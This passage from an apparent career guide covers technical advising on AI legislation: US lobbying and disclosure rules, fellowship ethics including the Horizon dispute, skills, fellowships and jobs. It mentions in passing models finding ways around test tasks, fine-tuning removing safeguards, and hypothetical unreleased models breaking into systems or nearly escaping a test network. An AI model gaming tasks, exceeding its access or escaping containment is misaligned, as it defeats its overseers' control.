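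| Training, management and everything else | $1,640,000 | No |

The charity has spent $270,000 on lobbying and is within both limits. If a busy session raised the cost of redlines and calls to $300,000, with a matching cut in research, its lobbying would total $360,000. It would then owe $15,000 in tax, which is 25 percent of the $60,000 excess. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years exceeded 150 percent of its limits for those years. Because this test counts only spending, an outside engineer who writes redlines for the charity without pay uses almost none of the limit.

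Private foundations, which fund much of this work, pay a tax on any money they spend on lobbying and can't earmark a grant for it, but they can still support a charity that lobbies. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a charity plans a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A foundation could give $180,000 without owing tax, but if it gave the full $200,000, it would owe tax on $20,000. A grant may therefore pay for an adviser's study but not for the marked-up legal text based on it.

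Social welfare organisations under section 501(c)(4) and trade associations under section 501(c)(6) may lobby without limit, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). Some groups run a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) organisation for campaigning. An adviser who works for both needs to record the hours worked for each.

### Which communications count

The current tax regulation in the eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, treats a message to a legislator or legislative staff as direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Specific legislation includes a proposal that has not been introduced if the charity supports or opposes it, so a comment on the June discussion draft could count. A paper on the state of AI testing that takes no view on any bill is not lobbying, even if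 the charity hands it to a legislator. A letter to an agency proposing detailed rules is not lobbying either, because an agency is not a legislative body.

A study may conclude that Congress should pass a bill and still fall within the exception, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not tell them to contact a legislator. In one of the regulation's examples, a study that finds a pesticide extremely harmful and supports a pending ban qualifies, but it would not if it told readers to write to undecided committee members. In another, a consultant's fact sheet fails the test because it omits experiments that dispute its conclusions.

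A charity also can't aim its study only at people on one side of the issue. The one-page brief on METR's time horizon would probably qualify for the exception because it gives the drawbacks of each option. Sending it to offices in both parties would strengthen its claim to the exception.

The exception to the lobbying rules for technical advice applies only if a committee or another governmental body asks for the advice in writing and in its own name, and every member of that body can see the answer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a written request from a committee qualifies, but a phone call from a senator's staff or a letter from an individual senator does not. The aides who ask for redlines often work for one member, so answering them is normally lobbying even though the office asked for the advice.

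An adviser can ask whether the committee would send the request instead. The exception would then cover opinions as well as facts, if the committee asks for opinions or they bear directly on its question. But members who oppose the bill would also see the answer, and some sponsors will not want that while they are still negotiating.

### Federal registration

The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not limit lobbying, but it requires people who do enough of it to register and report. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, which reproduces part of the Act, defines a lobbying contact as an oral or written communication with a covered official, on behalf of a client or employer, about legislation, rules or federal programs. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff and anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee". This last group would normally include fellows.

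A paid adviser becomes a lobbyist after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of their time for that client or employer on lobbying over three months. Preparation counts towards the 20 percent, so an adviser who works 60 days in a quarter reaches it at 12 days, even if they spent 11 of those days studying a bill before making two short calls. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains that an organisation with such an employee must register within 45 days if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An academic who is not paid for advising staff is not a lobbyist under the Act.

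The Act exempts testimony, published material, written comments in a public proceeding, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. The last exemption is wider than the tax exception because a single aide can make the request by phone. But the answer must be in writing, so discussing it with the aide afterwards could be a lobbying contact. It is also unclear whether suggested bill text counts as "specific information".

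The Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2018), a guide for charities, says that exempt communications do not count towards the 20 percent threshold. Under the stricter official guidance, they count if they support a lobbying contact. An adviser who prepares testimony and then phones members about the same bill should therefore count the preparation.

Here is how the two sets of rules treat five common acts by an adviser at a charity that has chosen the 501(h) test:

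| Act | Tax limit | Federal registration |
|---|---|---|
| Published brief | Doesn't count if it takes no view on specific legislation, or is fair to both sides and doesn't urge readers to contact legislators | Not a lobbying contact |
| Requested redline | Counts, unless a committee asked in writing and all its members can see the reply | Probably exempt if the reply is in writing |
| Unrequested redline | Counts | Lobbying contact |
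| Testimony | Counts if the charity offered it and it takes a view on a bill; exempt if the committee asked for it in writing | Not a lobbying contact |
| Call urging a member to vote a certain way | Counts | Lobbying contact |

### State and EU registers

Work on a state bill counts against a charity's 501(h) limit but not towards federal registration. States have their own lobbying registers and their own thresholds for registering. Super Lawyers' *Overview of Lobbying Law*, an article from a directory of attorneys, lists thresholds of $5,000 a year in New York, $5,000 a quarter in California and more than five hours of lobbying a month in Massachusetts. Short summaries like this leave out conditions, so an adviser should check with the state agency before the first meeting.

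The Commission, the Parliament and the Council jointly run the EU's transparency register, where organisations that try to influence EU law publish their interests, costs and main sources of funding. The register has no minimum threshold for money or hours spent on lobbying, and think tanks and universities sign up alongside companies. The law doesn't require registration, but an organisation generally can't meet a commissioner or get a long-term pass to the Parliament without it. An organisation does not normally need to register to answer an EU institution's direct request for facts or expertise.

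### Fellows and staff on loan

A fellow works inside a legislative office while an outside sponsor pays their salary. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) bans private money that tops up a member's office budget, but the House allows fellowships under certain conditions. An organisation outside the office should run the program, and members may not raise money for it. The committee also says a member should not give a fellow work that brings the sponsor "any direct or indirect benefit".

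The Senate bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them. It also makes supervisors report who pays the fellow and how much. The House had no such reporting rule when the watchdog group POGO reviewed both chambers' practice in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

The Senate did not enforce its rule well. Of 442 reports that Senate fellows filed between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14 percent did not name the source of the money. Other fellows never filed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found both required forms for only 30 percent of them.

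One of POGO's cases resembles what could happen with an AI bill. The American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee on a bill that would have let private companies test experimental reactors at government sites. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that ended up in the bill. POGO did not accuse the society of using the fellow to change the text, and nobody outside the committee knew which sections he had worked on. The society said it kept its fellows at arm's length.

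A criminal statute bars executive-branch staff, including specialists lent to a federal agency by a university or nonprofit, from working on particular matters that affect an outside employer's finances. It does not apply to congressional staff.

The rules on benefit and interest are easy to apply to a sponsor with something to sell. A fellow paid by a chip company, for example, should clearly not draft rules on chip sales. The rules on benefit and interest are much harder to apply to a donor who wants Congress to take a risk more seriously and would make no money if it did.

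### The dispute over the Horizon fellowship

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) is a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It started the program that became the Horizon Fellowship and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows in 2022. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

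Some critics saw a financial conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. Some experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported licences for advanced AI, but Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that these would protect the leading companies from competition. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University also feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other present harms.

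Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the program does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He also said rules on frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Several congressional offices said fellows worked under the direction of members or senior staff.

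A 2022 Open Philanthropy document is an awkward exception to the reply about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that applicants did not need any particular worldview.

The charge of financial self-interest looks weaker now than it did in 2023. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers and contains no general licence for building AI. Anthropic also asked Senator Wiener to soften SB 1047, which it probably would not have done if it expected strict rules to shut out its competitors. The complaint about priorities is harder to answer, because a donor can change what Congress pays attention to without owning shares. But Politico mainly showed who paid the fellows and where they worked. It had little evidence of what they changed in any bill, and offices already worried about catastrophic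 risk may have been the most likely to take a Horizon fellow.

Technology companies have paid for fellows too. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were among the companies supporting AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate. AAAS had earlier told POGO that congressional ethics staff normally help train its fellows.

Horizon is still growing its alumni network. In 2026 it was recruiting fellows for full-time roles in Congress, agencies and think tanks, with one or two years of funding. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that he considers privately funded fellowships broadly positive, but he asked why Congress relies on them when it could hire its own experts. Zwetsloot has similarly said he hopes programs like his will one day be unnecessary.

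### Company lobbying

Transformer, citing regulatory disclosures, reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Meta's spending was almost nine times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows.

Federal lobbying totals give only a rough comparison of company and philanthropic spending on AI policy. Companies report which issues they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, so Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety. The totals leave out state lobbying, campaign donations and grants to think tanks. Philanthropic spending looks much larger when those grants are included. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology two grants totaling $97 million, though the money paid for years of research on many subjects.

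A fellow also has access that a lobbyist's employer can't easily buy. Staff know that a Meta lobbyist speaks for Meta, and they can discount the advice accordingly. But they may treat a fellow as a colleague and share a draft before any outsider sees it. Trust helped a nonpartisan staffer outdo the lobbyists in *The Limits of Lobbying*, and a fellow may benefit from the same trust. That makes it more important for the office to know who pays the fellow.

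### Practices that protect trust

An adviser should disclose the original source of the money, because an intermediary's name may tell staff very little. POGO found that fellows of one institute correctly named it as their funder, although Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute were among the sponsors of its fellowship program. Shares and recent jobs matter as well. Two sentences at the top of a brief are enough:

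> The Example Institute pays my salary, and its largest donor is the Example Foundation. I worked at OpenAI until 2025 and still own shares in it.

Publishing advice lets critics point out its weaknesses. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, wrote that he had shared an AI licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the message's recipients not to post the proposal on the public internet. RAND told Politico that the document was not final, which is a fair reason to mark it as a draft but not to keep it from critics.

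Keeping facts and recommendations in separate documents helps an aide use the facts even if the member rejects the recommendation. It also helps a charity show which work was lobbying, although research it does mainly to support a redline may still count as lobbying.

An adviser who recommends something should also give the best case against it. For example, an adviser who recommends letting officials lower the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold should include the case for leaving that decision to Congress. Asking an opponent of the recommendation to read that case is a good way to check that it is fair.

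Disclosure does not solve every conflict of interest. Suppose an office asks a former OpenAI employee who still owns shares in the company to choose between two penalty clauses, and nobody else there understands the technical difference. The office knows about the shares but cannot tell whether they affected the answer. The adviser could sell the shares, or the office could get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the company. If neither is possible, the adviser should decline the work.

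Sponsors can set similar limits in advance. POGO places its own fellows in Congress, publishes their stipends, and talks to them during the placement only about pay, personnel and administrative matters. It sometimes requires them to sell assets or stay out of particular work. An AI fellowship that adopted the same limits would learn less from its fellows about pending bills, but it could show that it was not using them to influence those bills.

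## Skills, training and ways into the work

People who advise on AI bills may work as legislative assistants, fellows, agency engineers or think-tank analysts. Their training differs, but they need the same eight skills for the tasks they share.

### The skills

| Skill | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, current technical knowledge | Can explain training, fine-tuning, testing and security, and knows whom to call about the rest | Answers every question from one research specialty, or from how models worked two years ago |
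| Quick estimation | Gives a figure within minutes and says how far off it could be | Refuses to guess, or presents a guess to three decimal places |
| Close reading of legal text | Opens every cross-reference and notices an "and" that should be an "or" | Reads the sponsor's summary and assumes that the bill matches it |
| Short, plain writing | Puts the answer in the first two sentences, in words an aide can repeat | Explains the method first and leaves the aide to find the answer |
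| Knowledge of procedure | Knows who can change the text this week, and by when | Sends a sound amendment the day after markup |
| Calibrated speech under questioning | Says "I don't know, but I can find out by Thursday" | Sounds more certain as the questions become more hostile |
| Discretion | Keeps a draft within the office that shared it | Mentions one office's plans to another to seem well connected |
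| Work across parties | Gives both parties the same facts and can state each side's aim fairly | Adjusts the size of a risk to suit the listener |

Estimating well mostly means knowing when a rough answer is good enough. Suppose an aide asks whether a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover a university that trains a model on 1,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. The adviser can safely say no, because the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 30 to change the answer. If the estimate were 8 × 10^25, the adviser would have to say that they couldn't tell without the developer's records.

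Advisers can test their calibration by writing down predictions with a probability, such as "80 percent likely that the committee replaces the text before Thursday", and checking how many come true. If they are well calibrated, about eight in ten of their 80 percent predictions should come true. Ten predictions are too few to show much, but fifty are usually enough to reveal serious overconfidence.

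### What recruiters ask for

Fellowship notices support only part of this list. TechCongress' notice for early-career applicants, *the Congressional innovation Fellowship*, lists "some technical ability", good communication, initiative and the ability to explain technology to people who don't know it, but not government experience. Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Fellow* is for a mid-career person with a strong scientific or technical background. Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology, which applicants can show through a job, research, courses or serious self-study, according to Binghamton University's copy of its notice, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

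The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* trains conservatives who already work in policy, so it requires no technical background. It selects for judgement, including the ability to recognise trade-offs and take opposing views seriously.

None of these notices lists quick estimation or close reading of legal text as a qualification. The omission is surprising for TechCongress, whose 2027 advert includes "writing legislation" among a fellow's duties (TechCongress (2026)). TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* lists workshops on procedure, committees, memos and oversight letters in the three-week orientation, but none on drafting or reading statutes. Fellows presumably learn these skills in their offices, with help from legislative counsel. An applicant who can already check a definition can therefore be useful from the first week.

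### Machine learning, law and doctorates

Testing bodies need the most machine-learning expertise. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation develops ways to measure what models can do and tests them for risks of misuse and loss of control. The people who run these tests have to write code, set up tools for the model to use, and notice when it has found a way around the task.

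A congressional office needs less technical expertise. 80,000 Hours says a government adviser needs to be fluent enough to engage with the technology and the debates about it, but doesn't have to be a leading machine-learning researcher. For work on bills, a reasonable minimum is being able to estimate training compute, explain why fine-tuning can remove safeguards, and read an evaluation report closely enough to see how the scoring affected the result. Someone who has never trained or tested a model can learn these skills, but will find it harder to tell when a company's technical objection is an excuse.

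A law degree matters more when the hard question is what a court or agency may do, as with preemption, penalties, rulemaking powers and company ownership. An office can take such questions to legislative counsel or a committee's own lawyers, so a policy analyst needs to recognise a legal problem but doesn't have to solve it.

80,000 Hours generally advises against starting a doctorate for a policy career, because it can take more than six years and helps little except in research and some specialist posts. But several science fellowships require either a doctorate or a master's degree plus several years of work experience, so someone close to finishing a PhD has good reason to complete it. People who haven't started one can apply to programs that don't require it, such as TechCongress.

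### A practice programme

A reader can practise the main tasks alone by producing three documents.

Someone preparing for this work can practise by writing a one-page brief in a day, using a recent evaluation or incident report and a clause in a real bill that depends on it. The first hour is for writing the question an aide would need answered, the next three for reading, two more for drafting, and the last two for testing the page on someone else and cutting it. The brief can also help with applications. TechCongress asks applicants for a technology policy memo, and *We are making impact*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, shows that its semi-finalists for executive-branch fellowships write a one-page briefing memo. The draft should be the applicant's own work. Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, accepts AI help with brainstorming and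 editing but says reviewers notice when applicants use it to write large parts of their essays.

A newcomer can practice checking a bill's definitions by writing a two-page check in a week. They choose an early version of a California bill for which committee staff later published an analysis, and leave the analysis unread until the last day. They spend the first five days on the five-step test for definitions, with two days for the terms and cross-references, one to list ten systems, and two to test whether the definitions cover each system. On the sixth day, they write up the results for each system on the first page, then describe the three worst flaws and suggest repairs on the second. On the last day, they compare the check with the committee's analysis, which is an imperfect answer key because committee staff miss things too.

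**A comment with a redline on a live bill** may take two or three weeks. State bills are a good choice in early 2027, since many legislatures begin new sessions in January. The writer chooses one flaw, gives one case in which it does harm, and drafts replacement text, then sends the comment and redline to the sponsor's staff before the next deadline. Anyone who does this as part of a job should first ask whether it counts as lobbying.

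Score each test below 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no.

| Output | Test |
|---|---|
| Brief | A non-specialist who reads the page once can state the answer and the reason for it |
| Brief | Every number matches its source when you look it up again the next day |
| Brief | Every caveat could change the office's decision |
| Brief | The page says what new evidence would change the answer |
| Definition check | A second person who applies the definition to the same ten systems agrees with at least eight of your results |
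| Definition check | Your notes record a result for every defined term and cross-reference |
| Definition check | You found at least half the definition problems in the committee's analysis |
| Definition check | Each repair fixes its flaw without changing the result for a system you had right |
| Comment | The bill still works with the new words in it, including everywhere else it uses the same term |
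| Comment | The harmful case arises under the old text and disappears under the new |
| Comment | Someone who opposes your change agrees that you have described the current text fairly |
| Comment | The first page says who you are, who pays you and what you want changed |

The maximum score is 24, and 18 is a sensible target. Any output that scores zero on the first test needs to be redone, whatever the total. If the committee's analysis lists no problems with the definitions, the test on those problems doesn't apply and the target becomes 16 out of 22.

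Suppose the second person disagrees about four of the ten systems. The check deserves full marks if it labelled those four as unclear, because the disagreement confirms that finding. It earns no points if it presented all ten results as clear.

A beginner can't learn from the scheme whether an office would care about the problem they chose, so they need to ask someone who works in one. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new area of Washington policy. A finished brief gives the other person something specific to criticise.

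### Fellowships

Horizon closed applications for its 2027 fellowship on August 30, 2026. After written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, successful applicants train remotely and part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Horizon reports that nearly everyone finds a host. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship sends experienced professionals to executive-branch offices as soon as possible. Its virtual Career Accelerator, which runs from September 2026 to May 2027, is for people such as researchers who want to do policy projects alongside their work and professionals who need support while changing careers, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

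TechCongress fellows spend three weeks in orientation and about three more meeting with congressional offices before they choose one. For January 2026, the program sought up to 20 fellows, half for each party's offices (TechCongress), and placed 15. Applications for the January 2028 fellowship will open in summer 2027.

AAAS runs a much larger program for scientists and engineers, open to US citizens with a doctorate, or with a master's degree in engineering and three years of work experience. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) counts 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced that the 2026–27 round would add a group for AI in the legislative branch.

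Scholarly societies sponsor congressional fellows too. The American Physical Society takes physicists and people in related fields, and the University of Illinois' *Now Open* describes the terms. The American Political Science Association also has a program, and its *Prospective Fellow Resources* gives the terms.

| Program and year | Experience | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow, 2027 | Usually under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 base salary |
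| Horizon fellow, 2027 | Usually 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 base salary |
| Horizon senior fellow, 2027 | Usually 12 years or more | 12 months, renewable | $190,000 or more |
| TechCongress fellow, 2027 | 2 to 6 years, including graduate study | 10 months | $78,000 a year, paid monthly |
| TechCongress senior fellow, 2027 | 8 years or more | 12 months | $100,600 a year |
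| American Physical Society, 2026–27 | PhD, or a master's degree and 3 years | 12 months | $88,992 |
| American Political Science Association, 2025–26 | Set by the association | 9.5 months | $66,000 in total |

Horizon also pays every fellow $17,000 towards benefits. An engineer with four years' experience could qualify for both Horizon's $130,000 and TechCongress's annual rate of $78,000, or $65,000 over ten months. Fellows from the two programmes might do similar work. For AAAS, Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant* gives a range of $99,000 to $129,000, but Grantable is a grants directory, so the range is worth confirming with AAAS.

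The Foundation for American Innovation's program is an eight-week course for people who already have jobs. It takes two or three hours in a typical week, plus a weekend retreat, and offers a $1,500 stipend. The summer 2026 group had 20 places, according to the foundation's page *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, which uses the program's earlier name. The page lists 38 current and past participants, including 15 who worked in Congress, three of them as counsel. Applications for winter 2027 closed on October 30, 2026. The foundation's Samuel Hammond told Transformer that the shortage of technical talent was greatest on the right, so a conservative with technical training may face less competition for a staff job.

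People who already work in Congress can take other courses. R Street's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is for House and Senate policy staff. The Georgetown McCourt School's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* takes staff from both parties who develop policy, draft bills or oversee programs.

### Where fellows go next

Horizon says that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. TechCongress says that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in more policy-focused jobs. The two programs count different things, so Horizon's figure doesn't necessarily mean that more of its alumni work in policy. If policy jobs in companies counted as "policy and government" work, nearly all of TechCongress's alumni might qualify.

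Neither figure measures the fellowship's effect, because people who apply already want this kind of work. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* gives better evidence. This Harvard project compared fellows with finalists who did not take part, using data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US programs. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and remained more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting. Selectors may have chosen the finalists who were most likely to stay, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that fellowships bring people into government, though it doesn't show how many go on to work on AI bills.

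### Staff posts in Congress and the states

People can also get a job in Congress without a fellowship, since most staff jobs require few formal credentials. 80,000 Hours says that a strong performer can move from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. The first job may involve answering phones and covering subjects unrelated to AI. Staff often move next from a member's office that works on AI to a committee. Democratic applicants should find more committee openings than in 2026, because Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027.

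State posts are usually less competitive, and one technical hire can make a large difference to a small staff. California's science fellowship takes 15 people with PhDs each year, trains them for a month and places them in the legislature and executive branch in Sacramento, according to CCST, the council that runs it. The Rockefeller Institute's *NYS Science Policy Fellowship* describes a similar program in New York, whose 2025–27 fellows work in state agencies and the legislature. In other states the work can be intense and irregular. Texas does most of its lawmaking in five months every two years, and some legislative jobs last only for the session.

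### Testing bodies and think tanks

A specialist at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can tell lawmakers whether a test that a bill requires is feasible. Getting a federal agency job often takes months, but 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships as a way to avoid many of the usual hurdles.

The UK AI Security Institute does similar technical work and is exempt from normal civil service pay limits, which helps it compete for researchers. The UK science department also offers people from industry year-long placements in the public sector.

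The EU AI Office suits people who want to work on how the AI Act applies to general-purpose models. The European Commission generally hires EU citizens. It employs many specialists on fixed-term contracts, so applicants should check the length and renewal terms of each post.

Think tanks offer more time for research and are often open to people without US citizenship. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is one route into AI policy research in Washington. Some of GovAI's alumni, affiliates and staff have worked in the Senate, the Commerce Department, the UK institute and the EU office. Think-tank analysts can publish under their own names, which congressional aides usually can't, but the people drafting bills may not read their work.

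### Barriers

Most US federal jobs require citizenship, which rules out many applicants. TechCongress also accepts people eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, the program for some immigrants who came to the country as children. Some congressional staff jobs are open to green card holders, and the American Political Science Association accepts other foreign nationals who already have permission to work, though it can't sponsor visas.

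TechCongress fellows do not need a security clearance, but committees that handle classified material may hesitate to take someone without one. Most White House jobs require a clearance, which can take from a few months to more than a year, so applicants take a risk if they quit their current job expecting to start soon.

Location and hours are harder to negotiate than in technology companies. TechCongress fellows have to live in or near Washington because they support members of Congress at hearings and votes. Weeks of more than 60 hours are common when Congress is in session. Someone who can't move might do better in their own state's legislature or at a think tank that allows remote work.

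Pay deters many of the people Congress most needs. AI companies offer salaries and shares that a legislature can't match, and entry-level congressional pay is low even by Washington standards. Shares can also create a conflict of interest. TechCongress fellows must sign a statement that they have none, and the rule covers the finances of partners and dependents too. A researcher whose spouse works at an AI company would do well to raise this before applying.

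A ten-month fellow may have to start looking for another job after five months, just as they begin to understand the office. TechCongress says fellows rarely see a bill pass during their term. Those who want to follow one into law would benefit from asking early which permanent posts might open up, and from having enough savings to cover the gap between jobs.

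## How the work differs from research and from advocacy

A researcher, a technical adviser and an advocate may all work on the same bill, and some people do two of these jobs in one week. The table compares the jobs as if each person did only one.

| | Researcher | Technical adviser | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The researcher, within what funders will pay for | The office that has to decide | The organisation, through its goals |
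| Deadline | Months or years, and often movable | The next draft or vote | The next chance to win support |
| Standard of evidence | Other specialists can check and repeat the result | Good enough for this decision, with the doubts stated | Accurate, and convincing to the person who decides |
| Output | A paper, a dataset or a test | A brief, a redline or a set of options | Meetings, coalitions and votes |
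| Who gets credit | The named authors | Usually the member | The organisation and its allies |
| How you learn whether the work was good | Peer review, and other teams' attempts to repeat it | Staff ask again, and the clause works on real cases | The bill passes or a member changes position, perhaps for other reasons |
| Taking a side | Not required | Not required, but any interest needs disclosing | Required |

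An expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* says advocates must be "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take". An adviser may care just as much about the outcome, but the advice must still be useful to the office if it chooses an option the adviser dislikes.

### One question in three jobs

Suppose Congress has to decide whether a reporting law should cover models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a foundation model leaves this unclear because of its wording about commerce. The question is a practical one because the July breach of Hugging Face involved an unreleased model.

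A researcher would look for something to measure. In this invented case, a company lets her read the logs of 10,000 tasks that its unreleased models did for staff. She counts how often a model entered a computer system without permission, and finds no cases. The true rate could still be above zero. When a test finds no cases, a standard rule gives an upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

> highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tasks

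Here the limit is 3 in 10,000, so a company that runs a million such tasks a month could have up to 300 break-ins a month. The rule holds only if the tasks are independent and typical, which she would have to check. Getting access, agreeing on what counts as a break-in and having a second person read the logs might take her most of a year. Her paper would give the rate and its limits but would not settle whether the law should require reports.

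An adviser has four days to use that paper and call two engineers before staff return the text to legislative counsel. Staff need to know what wording they could use and what each version would fail to cover.

| Option | Change to the text | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave internal models out | Limit the reporting duty to models that outsiders can use | The government hears nothing if an unreleased model breaks into another company |
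| Cover all internal use | Write "in or affecting" commerce, "including use only by its developer", into the definition | Reports about unfinished models and failed experiments could swamp the agency |
| Cover internal use when an incident reaches outsiders | Make the same change, but require reports on unreleased models only for stolen weights or access to other people's systems | A model that nearly escapes a test network goes unreported |

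The adviser would warn staff that adding a sentence to just the reporting section might not work. That section applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover a model that falls outside the earlier definition. The adviser would also give staff the researcher's upper limit, because an agency that can handle five reports a month may not be able to handle 300.

An advocate for a safety group might want the bill to cover all internal use. She would look for committee members who already worry about cyberattacks, recruit organisations they trust, and remind them of the Hugging Face breach. If the sponsor is short of votes, the advocate has to decide whether to settle for reports on incidents that reach outsiders. An advocate for an AI company would do the same work to keep internal models out of the bill, and might cite the same study, which found no break-ins in 10,000 tasks.

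### Where the jobs overlap

The researcher in the example could have chosen her question because Congress was about to vote on it. Such research is close to advice, but it would still take her most of a year, and the vote might come first. She could help sooner by giving staff an early count with its upper limit.

Advocacy groups also employ people to write law. 80,000 Hours describes a typical post, general counsel and policy adviser, which involves drafting bill text and reviewing other people's proposals. The job requires an adviser's skills, but the organisation has already decided its position. The work can also include helping to weaken a bill. According to 80,000 Hours, Senator Wiener's team removed the outside audits from California's SB 53 as a concession to keep the bill moving. A group that wanted the audits then had to decide whether the rest of the bill was still worth supporting.

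The jobs are easiest to tell apart when the facts count against the option someone prefers. A researcher should publish those facts anyway, and an adviser should tell the office about them before the vote. An advocate must not deny them, but she isn't expected to start a meeting with them.

### Where a safety researcher adds most

80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas, and gives an example from drug policy. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. AI law could miss a changing threat in the same way, for instance by setting a fixed compute threshold while developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

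The example is weaker evidence that safety researchers should implement policy. 80,000 Hours describes implementation as including navigating the politics between agencies and writing language that holds up. A machine-learning researcher has no special skill at either. A careful reader or a lawyer could find many of the FRONTIER Act's flaws without an engineer's help.

Others think that strong researchers are too scarce to spare. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, met this argument in the comments on his essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. One reader wrote that AI companies would adopt a good method of making AI safe if it did not cost too much, and that few people have the talent for both technical research and political persuasion. Green-Lowe answered that he had no complaint about technical research but wanted to move people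 out of *governance* research, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI.

The scarcity argument is convincing when a law depends on a measurement that no one can yet make reliably. Redrafting could not have fixed the hypothetical amendment that set a 20-hour limit on METR's time horizon, because METR itself could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably. Someone who can build a better test may help that law more by working in a laboratory than in a Senate office. But the argument applies less to advice than to advocacy, because advice uses what a researcher already knows.

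It also treats the choice as all or nothing. A researcher who gives 5 percent of her working year to legislation has about two and a half weeks, which is enough to test the definitions in several bills. She can't build close relationships with staff in that time, and she may be unavailable on the afternoon when a committee replaces a bill's text. For someone with a strong research record, part-time advice is a sensible first step. A full-time move makes more sense for someone whose research a colleague could take over without much loss and whose advice legislative offices keep requesting.

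### The Center for AI Policy

Staff of the Center for AI Policy thought the AI safety field gave advocacy too little priority. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member's account, puts advocacy's share of AI safety funding at under 3 percent and repeats Green-Lowe's estimate that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe also guessed that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a good idea has no effect unless someone turns it into a proposal and brings it to the aide's office.

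The center opened in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It never had more than ten full-time employees. Green-Lowe joined as legislative director and ended up editing the center's model bill, managing the team and, until October 2024, writing its funding applications.

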